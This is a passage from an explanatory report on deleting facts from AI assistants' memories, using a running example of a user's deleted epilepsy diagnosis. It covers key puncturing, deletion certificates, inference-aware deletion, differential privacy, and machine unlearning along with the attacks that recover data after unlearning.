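- the seed above records 100 to 111;
- the seed above records 000 and 001;
- the seed of record 011.

From these seeds, the software can still compute seven of the eight keys. It can't compute the eighth because every seed above 010 is gone. This operation is called puncturing. Linera's tree has 32 levels, enough for about four billion items, and each puncture adds at most 32 seeds, or a little over a kilobyte, to the software's storage.

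Let $F(S, t)$ be the key that the tree gives for the item numbered $t$ when the stored seeds are $S$. A source record $o$ uses this key directly. A derived memory with parents $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ uses

$$k_o = \text{HKDF}\big(k_{p_1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, k_{p_m} \,\|\, F(S, t_o)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining the keys end to end and HKDF is a standard function that condenses them into one new key.

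In Maya's case, computing the key to the summary of 3 March requires the key to her message, and computing the key to the profile entry requires the key to the summary. Once the software punctures the message, neither key can be computed, so nobody has to find the profile entry or any backup that contains it. The last term, $F(S, t_o)$, gives each derived memory its own place in the tree, so Maya could also delete just the profile entry and keep the message it came from.

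Linera also encrypts embeddings, in groups of up to 64, with each group under a key made from the keys of all its members. Before a puncture, the software decrypts the groups that contain affected items, and afterwards it rebuilds them without those items. Older copies of these groups become unreadable because one of the keys needed to open them no longer exists.

### The game behind the guarantee

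Ameur and colleagues define the guarantee as a game. The attacker fills the memory with texts of their choosing and decides which items are derived from which. At some points the attacker hands over two texts of equal length, and the system flips a coin once and stores either the first or the second of each pair. Throughout, the attacker sees every encrypted item ever written, including overwritten ones. The attacker then has items deleted, on the condition that every item stored from a pair is among the deleted ones or descends from one. Finally, the attacker receives the current keys and guesses how the coin fell. The attacker's advantage is

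$$\big|\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,\big|,$$

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty.

The proof shows that the advantage is negligible for any attacker with realistic computing power, provided the encryption is sound and the hash functions behave like random ones. An attacker who tried $2^{64}$ hashes would gain an advantage of less than $2^{-155}$ from them. A store that gives each item its own key loses the game immediately, because the attacker can have a parent deleted and then read its child.

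The game covers only descendants that the software has recorded. If the lineage omits the link from the message to the summary, the summary's key doesn't depend on the message's key, and the puncture leaves the summary readable. The encryption covers everything inside the closure, but the guarantee also depends on the lemma from the previous section, that nothing outside the closure depends on the deleted message if everything in the writer's context counts as a parent.

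### What the attacker recovered

The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B to write the memories for ten LoCoMo conversations with 5,953 turns between them. The researchers planted 71 secrets and then deleted the messages that contained them. The attacker had every file and the keys still in use. A secret counted as recovered if any of four methods worked:

- reading the exact secret in a memory that the attacker could decrypt;
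- finding it in the raw bytes of the files;
- using a leftover embedding to pick the true sentence out of 100 similar ones;
- finding a derived memory that still mentioned the secret's topic.

The model wrote memories in two ways, either from a whole session together with earlier summaries or from four turns at a time.

| Protection | Recovered, whole sessions | Recovered, four turns at a time |
|---|---|---|
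| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| One key per item, or per epoch | 67 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
| Linera | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

Linera's zeros are what the proof predicts, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The middle row is more informative about other systems. Encrypting each item separately protected only a handful of the secrets, because the model had copied 60 of the 71 word for word into its own memories when it read whole sessions, and 68 when it read four turns. A smaller version of the model had copied 14 of 35. It is not known whether the strongest current models copy more or less, but this affects only the first two rows.

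### What the guarantee costs

Linera deletes every memory that was written with the deleted message in view, including unrelated ones. In the test with the smaller model, deleting one message destroyed an average of 58 derived memories, out of an average of 193 per conversation.

Suppose a memory has $f$ source messages behind it, counting those that reached it through earlier summaries. If the user deletes a random share $p$ of all messages, the memory survives only if none of its $f$ messages is among them, which has a probability of about

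$$(1-p)^f.$$

With 1% of the messages deleted and $f = 130$, the assistant keeps $0.99^{130} \approx 0.27$ of such memories and loses 73%. With $f = 4$, it keeps $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$ and loses 4%.

The table shows results for the larger model. Answer quality (0 to 100) measures how many words the model's answers share with the correct ones. It covers only questions whose evidence was not deleted.

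| How the model writes | Average $f$ | Predicted loss at 1% | Measured loss at 1% | Answer quality before | After deletion | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 181.5 | 77.2% | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Four turns at a time | 3.8 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

Ameur and colleagues predicted a loss of 77.2% by applying the formula to each memory separately and averaging the results. This is lower than the 84% the formula gives for 181.5, because memories from early in a conversation have few messages before them and usually survive. The gap between the predicted 77.2% and the measured 73.0% may well be chance. The measured figure averages only three random draws, and in the run used for the questions, 831 of 2,229 memories survived, a loss of 63%.

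Two remedies reduce this loss. The first is re-derivation, shown in the last column, in which the same model rewrites the lost memories using only the messages and memories that remain. After 1% of the messages were deleted, re-derivation rewrote 169 of the 272 sessions in 19 minutes. Like replay, it works only if the assistant has kept the original messages.

The second remedy is to let the model read very little at a time. With four-turn windows, only 57 short rewrites were needed, and the answers were better even before any deletion. The improvement in answers may not carry over to stronger models. Ameur and colleagues suggest that short excerpts helped because a small model leaves out less when it has less to summarise. A model that sees four turns and no earlier memories also can't write an entry connecting something from March with something from May, which users may want from an assistant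 with a long memory.

Existing software is far from this design. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages each time, so nearly every memory written after a deleted message derives from it. When Ameur and colleagues connected Linera to mem0 and deleted the messages containing secrets, 1 of 11 memories survived in a short run and 3 of 130 in a longer one.

The computing required is small by comparison. With a million stored items, each with only a few ancestors, a deletion took about 9 milliseconds. A search took a third of a second, because the software compares the question with every embedding. After 100 deletions, the stored seeds took up 95 kilobytes. The software can reduce them to a single seed by re-encrypting all the still-readable data with a new seed, which took a minute.

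### What destroying a key can't undo

In the game, the attacker gets the keys only after the deletion. Someone who copied the stored seeds on 1 May can compute the key to Maya's message for as long as they keep the copy, whatever the provider does on 2 May. If the provider's nightly backup includes the file of seeds, Maya's message is as recoverable as it would have been without encryption. Replacing the file with its punctured version can also leave the old one in the drive's free space. Ameur and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the seeds in a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys and not release them, or in a file that only the computer's own security chip can open.

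The assistant also has to decrypt memories to use them. Linera holds the embeddings in working memory for searching, so an attacker inside the running system at that moment can see them unencrypted. Deletion does not remove anything that left the store earlier, such as an email the assistant wrote for Maya, or anything in the model's weights.

Linera hides what a deleted item said but leaves a trace of it, because it does not encrypt the lineage, item sizes or creation times. In June, a thief could see that something arrived on 3 March, how long it was and how many memories came from it. This reveals little about most people, but it could matter if the thief already knows that Maya saw a doctor that day.

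Linera also leaves Maya's three clues readable, since she never asked the assistant to delete them.

### What a deletion certificate proves

Some systems issue a signed receipt after a deletion. The system that Chakraborttii and colleagues built hashes together the user's identifier, the old and new epoch numbers and the time, then signs the result with the company's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the company issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it since.

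In what Chakraborttii and colleagues call verifiable erasure, a reader can verify the certificate's signature but not whether the company destroyed the key. A company that kept a copy would produce exactly the same certificate. The record also doesn't identify the deleted embeddings, so it can't show that Maya's was among them.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that queries each of its stores again after a deletion and seals a receipt for the deletion only once it has confirmed that the entries are gone. This check catches entries that the deletion missed, such as those in a summary table. The system leaves backups and copies on other devices alone, so the check doesn't cover them. The seal is also weak evidence for outsiders, because the same secret key makes and checks it, so anyone who can check a receipt could have forged it. On older versions of the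 database, the software uses no key at all.

Ameur and colleagues make the stronger claim that, with Linera, an operator can show that "no key exists, anywhere" that would decrypt the forgotten message. Their proof doesn't support this, because it assumes that nobody kept the old seeds. The operator held the seeds until the deletion and is the one party that could have kept them without anyone knowing. No certificate can rule out a copy, since copying data leaves no mark on the original. Hardware can partly solve this. If the seeds never leave a security chip, the chip can sign a statement that it has destroyed them, but Maya then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. NIST notes the same trade-off for drives with a built-in erase command, which users can rely on only as far as they trust the manufacturer.

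A deletion certificate can also be correct when it is issued and later stop being useful. In *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, Ramesh (2026) studied a memory that gives each stored item a weight. He or she showed that removing an item with zero weight changes nothing at the time but can change the results after another item is added.

A signed receipt is still useful because it commits the company to a specific statement at a specific time. If Maya's message turns up in a stolen backup a year later, and the thief has the key that opens it, she has written proof that the company said the key was gone.

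## Can an agent prevent a deleted fact from being inferred and stay useful?

Maya's clinic appointment, her lamotrigine reminder and her remark about driving would all remain even with a complete lineage and a destroyed key. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, these three clues raised a reader's estimate of the probability that she has epilepsy from 2% to 72%. An assistant could weaken the clues in four ways, all of which statistical agencies have tried on their own figures.

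| Remedy | What agencies do | What it would mean for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Delete more | Withhold harmless figures too (complementary suppression) | The assistant also deletes some of the clues |
| Keep less detail | Round or group figures (coarsening) | "Neurology clinic" becomes "medical appointment" |
| Add noise | Change figures at random (noise infusion) | The assistant sometimes recalls a clue wrongly |
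| Forbid the answer | Refuse an order for a table | The assistant keeps the clues and declines to discuss her health |

### Deleting more

In MemCut, three well-chosen deletions were enough to keep the average secret from being inferred, but only because the researchers had listed every way to derive it. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) describes what a database should do when it has such a list.

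In their example, a table holds names, cities and area codes, and a rule links the city of Irvine to two area codes, 714 and 949. Alice enters her area code, and later her city, Irvine. If she then deletes the area code, a reader can still use the city to narrow it to two possibilities, so the database has to delete the city as well. If she had entered the city first, the database could keep the city, because a reader could already have narrowed down the area code before she entered it.

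They call this standard pre-insertion post-erasure equivalence. After a deletion, nobody can use the rules to infer more about the deleted value than they could have inferred when it arrived. Let $\mathrm{dep}(c, D)$ be the set of rules that connect a value $c$ to other values in the database $D$, directly or through a chain. If $D_{\text{in}}$ is the database when $c$ arrived and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the database after the deletion, the standard requires

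$$\mathrm{dep}(c,\ D_{\text{out}} + c) \subseteq \mathrm{dep}(c,\ D_{\text{in}}).$$

The left side puts $c$ back for the purposes of the check, since a rule counts only when all its values are present.

The software first collects every rule that could help someone infer the deleted value, and skips those whose values all arrived before it. To block a rule, it has to delete one of the values that the inference starts from. But a reader might be able to infer that value from others, and then some of those have to go too. The cost of deleting $c$ is therefore

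$$\text{cost}(c) = 1 + \sum_{\text{rules that infer } c} \ \min_{v \,\in\, \text{rule}} \text{cost}(v).$$

The algorithm starts from values that no rule can infer, each of which takes one deletion to remove. It works up to the target, counting the deletions needed, then goes back down, choosing the value in each rule that needs the fewest. This gives the smallest possible set of deletions if no chain of rules loops back on itself. In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

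Suppose one rule infers Maya's epilepsy from the three clues together. The assistant then has to delete two facts, the diagnosis and one clue. If a separate rule infers it from each clue alone, the assistant has to delete four facts, the diagnosis and all three clues.

Chakraborty and colleagues deleted random values from five datasets and counted how many extra deletions each one required. They compared their method with one that also breaks every rule with as few deletions as possible but ignores when each value arrived.

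| Dataset | Number of rules | Extra deletions | Extra deletions, ignoring arrival times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 | 0.3 | 321 |
| Tax records | 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Campus sensors | 5 | 5.4 | 1,022 |
| Conference submissions | 3 | 3.8 | 75 |
| Customer orders | 6 | 17.6 | 722 |

Most of the saving comes from leaving older data alone, so the tax records, where each person's data arrives all at once, show none. The overhead is low enough for practical use, but each dataset needed only 3 to 11 rules, which came from the database's own structure, from software that searches for patterns, or from the researchers. Nobody has a list of rules for what people tell an assistant. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, splits what a reader can still learn into a part that passes through known rules,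 which the system can control, and a remainder called slack, which it can only estimate or report. In an assistant's memory of a user, most of what a reader can still learn is probably slack.

The rules also can't record how strongly a clue suggests the deleted fact. A weak clue is either treated as if it gave the fact away or left off the list. Each of Maya's three clues raises the estimate only to 9%, so a cautious designer would delete far too much, while a relaxed one would keep all three.

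Extra deletions can even reveal information about the secret. In the follow-up's example, a company deletes an employee's salary band. A rule links team and job title to salary, but only from band B3 upwards, so the software also deletes the team and title only if the salary is B3 or higher. Anyone who notices the missing team and title can infer that the employee probably earns at least a B3 salary. According to the same paper, controlling both what remains and what the pattern of deletions reveals is largely an open problem.

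### Keeping less detail

Coarsening doesn't need a list of rules, because a vaguer record is weaker evidence for almost everything. Suppose the assistant changes "neurology clinic" to "medical appointment" and "lamotrigine" to "medicine", and each vaguer record multiplies the odds of epilepsy by 1.5 instead of 5. With the remark about driving unchanged, the estimated probability of epilepsy falls from 72% to 19%. But the assistant can no longer remind Maya which tablets to take or tell her where her appointment is.

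Ordinary summarising doesn't prevent a deleted fact from being inferred, because summaries tend to keep facts like a diagnosis. The software has to deliberately remove the detail that reveals the deleted fact, and in Maya's case that detail is also the useful one.

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared coarsening, noise and filtering in one experiment. In its scenario, an outside app, such as a meal planner, talks to a user's assistant and might work out from the replies that the user has diabetes. The experiment used 320 pairs of invented users whose memories were identical except for four to six entries about one sensitive attribute, and sent the same 16 ordinary requests to each user's assistant. A classifier tried to tell which user in each pair had the attribute, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for personalisation.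 The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B.

| What the replying model receives | Telling the two users apart | Personalisation for the user with the attribute | Same personalisation for the user without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed general instruction, no memory | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| The text of the relevant memories | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| The same text with sensitive items replaced by placeholders | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
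| The text, with a filter on the reply | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| A noisy choice of instruction, fixed amount of noise | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| A noisy choice of instruction, noise planned in advance | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The placeholders hid the attribute completely, but the test guaranteed this result because the paired memories differed only in the items that the placeholders replaced. The placeholders also made the assistant less useful than one with no memory, which scored higher on wanted personalisation and gave less unwanted advice. Kim and colleagues found the same with the two other models they tested.

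*MemPrivacy* (2026) reports a negligible loss of usefulness from placeholders, but the user's own device keeps the real values and puts them back into the reply. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) keeps exact values in protected storage and restores them when the task needs them and the user agrees. Both designs hide details from a remote model. Deletion also requires erasing the stored values, which leaves the software nothing to restore.

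### Adding noise

Suppose the assistant should answer correctly 99% of the time when asked whether Maya takes lamotrigine, whichever answer is true. It then says yes with probability 0.99 if she does and 0.01 if she doesn't. Differential privacy limits the ratio of these probabilities to $e^\varepsilon$, so

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} = \ln 99 \approx 4.6.$$

An assistant that recalls a yes/no fact with accuracy $p$ needs a privacy loss $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, its accuracy can't exceed 62%, and a reminder that is wrong about a medicine more than one time in three is worse than none. Accuracy of 99% needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.6, which protects the fact very little because a reader's odds on it can change by a factor of 99.

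Spreading a fact over several records makes this worse. If the limit is 0.5 for each record, a fact that appears in eight records, about the average in MemCut, has a limit of $8 \times 0.5 = 4$. That allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^4 \approx 55$, enough to raise an estimate from 2% to 53%. To keep the limit for the whole fact at 0.5, the limit for each record would have to be 0.0625, and the assistant would recall each one correctly 52% of the time.

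Noise can hide individuals in a statistic and keep it useful because one person hardly affects the answer. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, a count of lamotrigine users among a million people is typically off by about one. An agent's memory is about a single person, who wants it to recall their details, so noise that hid those details would also make the memory less useful.

Kim and colleagues' system, DP-MemView, avoids adding noise to the facts. The replying model never sees the memories, only an instruction from a fixed public list, such as "give blood-sugar-conscious advice". Trusted software reads the memories, gives each instruction $v$ a score $u(v)$ between 0 and 1, and draws one at random with probability

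$$\Pr[v] \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\, u(v)}{2\,\Delta u}\right),$$

where $\Delta u$ is the most that the protected attribute can change any score. The software keeps a running total of the privacy loss for each attribute. A memory about cheap low-sugar meals might count towards both diabetes and debt. When a draw would push a total over its cap, the model gets the general instruction instead.

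In the version with a fixed amount of noise, the cap was 2 and each draw used two thirds of a unit, so an attribute had three draws before the assistant stopped using that part of its memory. Three draws are enough for 16 requests but not for years of use. Each draw was also close to random. If the attribute can move a score from 0 to 1, the best instruction is only $e^{1/3} \approx 1.4$ times as likely to be drawn as the worst.

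Compared with no memory, the fixed-noise version raised both wanted and unwanted personalisation by 0.08, and the version with noise planned in advance raised both by 0.13. The two scores use different checklists, so they are only roughly comparable, but similar increases are to be expected because an assistant that treats diabetics and non-diabetics almost alike can't help only the diabetics. When Kim and colleagues removed the randomness and always used the best-scoring instruction, wanted personalisation rose to 0.60 and unwanted fell to 0.05, but the classifier's score rose from 0.49 to 0.75.

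The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the memories that might suggest each attribute. If the list omits Maya's remark about driving, the limit doesn't cover that remark, so this remedy also fails when a derivation is unknown. The memories stay in storage unchanged, so the limit doesn't protect against someone who steals the files.

Other work on noise for agents has the same difficulties. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) adds randomness to the choice of which memories an agent keeps, but doesn't change the contents of those memories. Its basic guarantee covers one memory at a time and weakens when several belong to the same user. *DP-MIND* (2026) adds noise to long documents before sending them to a remote model, and lists severe loss of usefulness as one of the problems to solve. It uses a trusted program on the user's side to compare the noisy text with the original and repair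 the answers. That doesn't help with deletion, because the program needs the original, which the user wants deleted.

### Forbidding the answer

An answer filter checks the assistant's replies before they are sent and leaves its memory unchanged. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the filter lowered the classifier's score only from 0.84 to 0.79, because a reply can avoid the word "diabetes" and still recommend a dinner for a diabetic.

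A filter also needs some record of what to block, and that record can reveal the secret. A list of forbidden topics containing "Maya: epilepsy" would expose the diagnosis to anyone who obtained the list. The keyed fingerprint that Saleh and colleagues used for their write filter is safer, but it matches only the exact text, so a changed capital letter or an extra space gets past it. It also protects a diagnosis less well than it protects a random code, because anyone who obtained the key could compute the fingerprints of a few thousand diseases and see which one matched.

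*LEDGER* (2026) describes an agent memory that stores facts in labelled slots. When a user deletes a fact, the software erases the slot's current and past values and leaves a marker without a value. The assistant can decline questions about the deleted period without knowing the answer. However, a marker in a slot for medical conditions still reveals that a condition was recorded.

A request to delete a fact can itself contain the fact. "Please forget that I have epilepsy" is a new message that states the diagnosis. Similarly, in an example from *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026), a user asks an assistant to forget "the update where I said I now own four bikes". The software has to act on such a message and then delete it, along with anything it wrote while reading it. A delete button next to the original message avoids this problem, but only if the user knows which message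 to delete.

An assistant can reveal a deleted fact without stating it. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) considers an attacker who already suspects a diagnosis of pneumonia and asks the system how probable that word is as a reply. Even if the assistant never says "pneumonia", it may give the word a suspiciously high probability. This attack is harder against products that show only the finished reply.

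### Comparing before and after

A successful deletion changes the assistant's memory, and an observer who sees the memory before and after can compare the two. This is a differencing attack, the same method that reveals a new colleague's illness by comparing the number of ill staff before and after they joined. With an agent's files, it takes no skill. Someone with the backups from 1 May and 3 May can find what Maya deleted by listing the entries that appear only in the first.

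Researchers first found the problem in trained models. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) queried a classifier with a person's record before and after the owner retrained it without that record, and used the difference to judge whether the record had been in the original training data. For one well-built decision tree, an attack on the original model alone scored about 0.5 on the scale above, no better than guessing. An attack using both versions scored 0.89, so deleting the record made it easier to detect that the record had been there. Adding differential privacy stopped the attack, as did publishing only the classifier's final answer without its probabilities.

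Later attacks recover the content of the deleted data. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) rebuilt deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression models. *TRACE* (2026) recovers text that developers have removed from a language model by adjusting its weights. The attacker needs the weights from before and after the removal. Words whose embeddings changed at all probably appeared in the deleted text, so the attack builds sentences from this short list of words, favouring those that are likely under the old model but not the new one. On invented author biographies, it recovered 61% to 96% of the deleted passages in full, depending on the model and the removal method.

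An agent that changes its behaviour after a deletion gives a weaker version of the same signal. If a meal planner receives suggestions without late-night snacks in April and with them from 2 May, its operator can ask what changed that day. A memory with no visible effect would be safe from this comparison but useless. Deletion can avoid the signal only if outsiders never saw the earlier behaviour.

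Deleting one person's data can also expose other people's, as Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose five people on a team earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and their shared assistant reports the median, 50. Alice, who earns 70, deletes her entry, and the assistant now reports 40, the lower of the two middle values. She has learned a colleague's salary. Software can do some tasks with strong privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some of these tasks, an attacker who controls a handful of records can delete them one at a time and reconstruct nearly everyone else's data from the updated answers.

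Their attack works even when the software recomputes everything perfectly without the deleted records. Meeting a definition of deletion that such recomputation satisfies therefore doesn't prevent the attack. Deletion-as-control is one such definition, and Yao and colleagues' replay comes close to meeting it. The paper describing the attack proposes adding a requirement that deletions reveal nothing more about the remaining data than the first answer and the deleted values already did. This requirement matters for an assistant that a family or team shares, but much less for one that only Maya uses.

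### Why no method can rule out every inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to published statistics should not let anyone learn more about a person than they could have learned without them. Inference-level deletion, taken literally, sets the same goal for an agent's remaining memories. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork published a proof, developed with the cryptographer Moni Naor, that no useful release can meet this goal if readers may have any outside knowledge.

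The proof constructs a piece of outside knowledge that is worthless without the release and decisive with it. Write the secret as a string of bits $s$. Let $w$ be an equally long string that readers learn from the release and could not have predicted. A useful release must contain something of this kind, since otherwise nobody would need it. The outside knowledge is

$$z = s \oplus w,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they agree. To someone without the release, $w$ is random, so $z$ looks random too and reveals nothing about $s$. Someone with the release computes $z \oplus w = s$. The full proof also handles releases that reveal $w$ only approximately, and a $w$ that is only partly unpredictable.

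Suppose Maya's brother has written in a notebook that her diagnosis is on the page of his medical dictionary whose number equals the grams of flour in her Sunday cake. A thief with only the notebook can't learn the diagnosis, but one who also has the assistant's cake recipe can look it up. Nobody would think of deleting the flour weight to protect the diagnosis. Any remembered fact could serve as such a key, so an assistant that deleted every possible key would have no memory left.

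The notebook is contrived, and her brother had to know the diagnosis to write it. The theorem shows that no one can keep a promise that covers all possible outside knowledge, not that ordinary outside knowledge is often dangerous. Any workable promise therefore has to name a baseline and limit how much the memory adds to it. Dwork drew the same conclusion. Her construction works even against people who aren't in the database, so differential privacy limits only the difference that a person's own record makes.

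### Which inferences count as a failed deletion

Researchers who test agents disagree on the baseline, and what happens to Maya's clues depends on which one is used. The table applies three baselines to her case, using the invented probabilities. The last column shows her case if she had told the assistant about her epilepsy on 25 March, after all three clues had arrived.

| What a reader may learn | Chance of epilepsy allowed | What the assistant deletes | If she had told it on 25 March |
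|---|---|---|---|
| What the twin's memory shows, the twin having received everything except the diagnosis | 72% | The message and everything derived from it | The same |
| What the memory showed just before the diagnosis arrived | 2% | Those and the clues | The message and everything derived from it |
| What people without access to Maya's memory know | 2% | Those and the clues | Those and the clues |

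The middle row is the database standard, and it works badly for Maya. Whether she keeps her lamotrigine reminder depends on whether she mentioned the tablets before or after the diagnosis, even though the reader would draw the same conclusion either way.

The narrow view, in the first row, counts only the influence of the deleted record. Software with a complete lineage can apply it, and an auditor can check the result. It also respects the rest of what Maya told the assistant, including her request for a reminder to take lamotrigine. If the assistant silently deleted that reminder to hide her diagnosis, she could miss doses. Formal definitions lean this way too. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) points out that users' own actions can create dependencies that a service can't track, and leaves it to users to delete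 the consequences.

On the wide view, a deletion has failed if someone can work out the fact from the user's remaining data. Zhang and colleagues take this position, and so do Wang and Zhang, who make an exception for what a model could infer about anybody. Recognising Paris in any photo of the Eiffel Tower is a general ability, but rebuilding a deleted fact from the user's own photos is a leak. Maya is no better off if a colleague learns her deleted fact from the tablets instead of the message. She would also struggle to find the clues herself among thousands of entries, while the assistant holds them all and has a model that is good at combining them.

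The wide view has no natural stopping point, though. The 2026 follow-up to the database paper warns that a deletion can be adequate when it happens and fail later, because new data strengthens a link that was weak at the time. It also argues against requiring that the reader end up with a low belief in the deleted fact. Maya's brother may already be 90% sure, and no deletion will change that. A system can only limit how much its own memories change a reader's belief.

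Such a limit would be a compromise between the two views. If the assistant's memories may multiply a stranger's odds by at most five, Maya can keep one clue, and the stranger's estimate stays at 9%. But nobody can reliably calculate how strong each clue is. More modestly, the assistant could show Maya the entries that a current model flags as possible clues and let her choose which to keep. She might delete the remark about driving and keep the reminder. The provider couldn't promise that the list was complete, but Maya would know which of the listed clues she had kept.

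## What can still hold the fact outside the memory store?

Suppose that on 2 May the provider deletes Maya's diagnosis, everything derived from it and the clues she chose to give up. By then, copies of the fact may already exist outside the memory store. The provider may have trained a newer model on her chats, and the assistant may have added the diagnosis to her calendar, emailed it to a hotel or shared it with another company's agent. The deletion changes none of these copies, and the fact can return to the store from some of them.

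### Removing a fact from the weights

A remark has no address in the weights, because training on one text slightly changes a great many of them and later training changes them again. The usual definition of exact removal applies the idea of a twin to training. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ all the training texts and $D_f$ the texts to forget. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call a removal procedure $U$ exact when

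$$U(A(D),\, D_f) \;\sim\; A(D \setminus D_f),$$

where $\sim$ means that both sides produce any given model with the same probability. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) proves that a faster method achieves this for one special type of network. For a large language model, the standard way is to train again without the texts, which costs too much to repeat for every request.

Developers therefore approximate. They continue training the existing model for a short time, looking for weights $\theta$ that minimise

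$$\lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta).$$

$L_f$ falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted texts, and $L_r$ rises if it gets worse at everything else. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between these terms. After this training, the model usually fails direct questions about the unwanted texts, but several simple operations can bring the answers back.

Compressing a model can restore facts it was trained to forget. Developers often round weights to four bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning changed a weight only slightly, the rounded weight can be the same as it would have been without unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place, and 83% after four-bit rounding.

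Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also recover a forgotten fact. Language models choose their words partly at random, but most tests check only the most likely answer. If a model gives a forgotten fact in 1% of its replies, the probability that at least one of 64 replies contains it is $1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies to each question, scored how much each revealed from 0 to 1, and kept the most revealing one. Nearly every unlearning method they tested leaked more as the number of replies grew.

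Their own example shows a weakness of this measure. A news article in the training data said that bus route 669 would replace route 666, and three unlearned models gave 669 within 64 tries. So did a model retrained without the article, presumably because 669 is an easy guess. Repeated sampling finds lucky guesses as well as leaks, so the rate means little without comparison to a model trained without the fact.

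A little more training can also restore the knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models unlearned with two common methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on questions about biological and computer attacks. Those that regained little had mostly lost their general abilities. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), even training on sentences about other people can restore forgotten facts if the sentences have the same format, so a provider could revive a fact with a routine update.

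Newer methods hold up better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed five topics from a model, then trained it again on two of them and tested it with 60 questions about the other three. The model got 3 right after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000. Rounding the weights to eight or four bits brought back nothing. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the model rounded to four bits retained less than a retrained model on three of four measures and about one point more on the fourth. These are good results against known attacks, but they don't prove that the information is gone.

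Most of these tests use text that the model had learned well. One remark in one chat is probably much harder to extract, both before and after unlearning.

Even exact retraining is open to a before-and-after comparison by someone who kept the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, compared the two versions word by word. If the old model gives a possible next word the probability $p_{\text{old}}$ and the retrained one gives it $p_{\text{new}}$, the attack scores the word as

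$$\log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}),$$

with $w$ above 1, which exaggerates whatever the deleted texts had taught the old model. Given the first half of each deleted passage, the retrained version of a small model called Phi-1.5 reproduced the second half exactly for 0.4% of passages. The old version alone managed 10.1%, and the attack using both managed 22.4%. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the comparison added less, raising the rate from 38.4% to 43.8%. The attacker needs the old weights or saved word probabilities, which users of a hosted assistant don't normally have but the provider does.

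Retraining also leaves a fact in place if other training texts repeat it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) therefore uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the underlying knowledge or behaviour.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by building a model that doesn't memorise facts. A limited-memory language model learns during training to look facts up in a database, so deleting a fact's database entries should be enough to remove it. Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested this in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. They deleted a fact, along with every entry that stated it under another name, and asked the model about it with the lookup switched on and then off. They did this 12,228 times, using six styles of question.

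The model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases with database lookup turned off, so its weights held almost none of the deleted information. When lookup was on, the result depended on what else was in the database.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, with 54.6 million facts | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Small, with each fact stored once | about 33% | 3.7% |
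| Small, with facts stored only under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Small, with similar facts that have different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Small, with reworded facts that have the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the last row, deleting the entry for the capital of the United States left another entry that named Washington, D.C. as the seat of government. The model looked up that entry and answered correctly. The lookup software made this more likely because it returned the closest entry even when nothing matched well. The model had answered only a third of these questions before deletion, so 13.6% means that about two in five of the facts it could state survived.

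The model had only 382 million weights, so the audit doesn't show whether a strong assistant could work this way. But an ordinary assistant already works this way for facts about its users, as long as the provider doesn't train on their chats.

### When the weights and the memory refill each other

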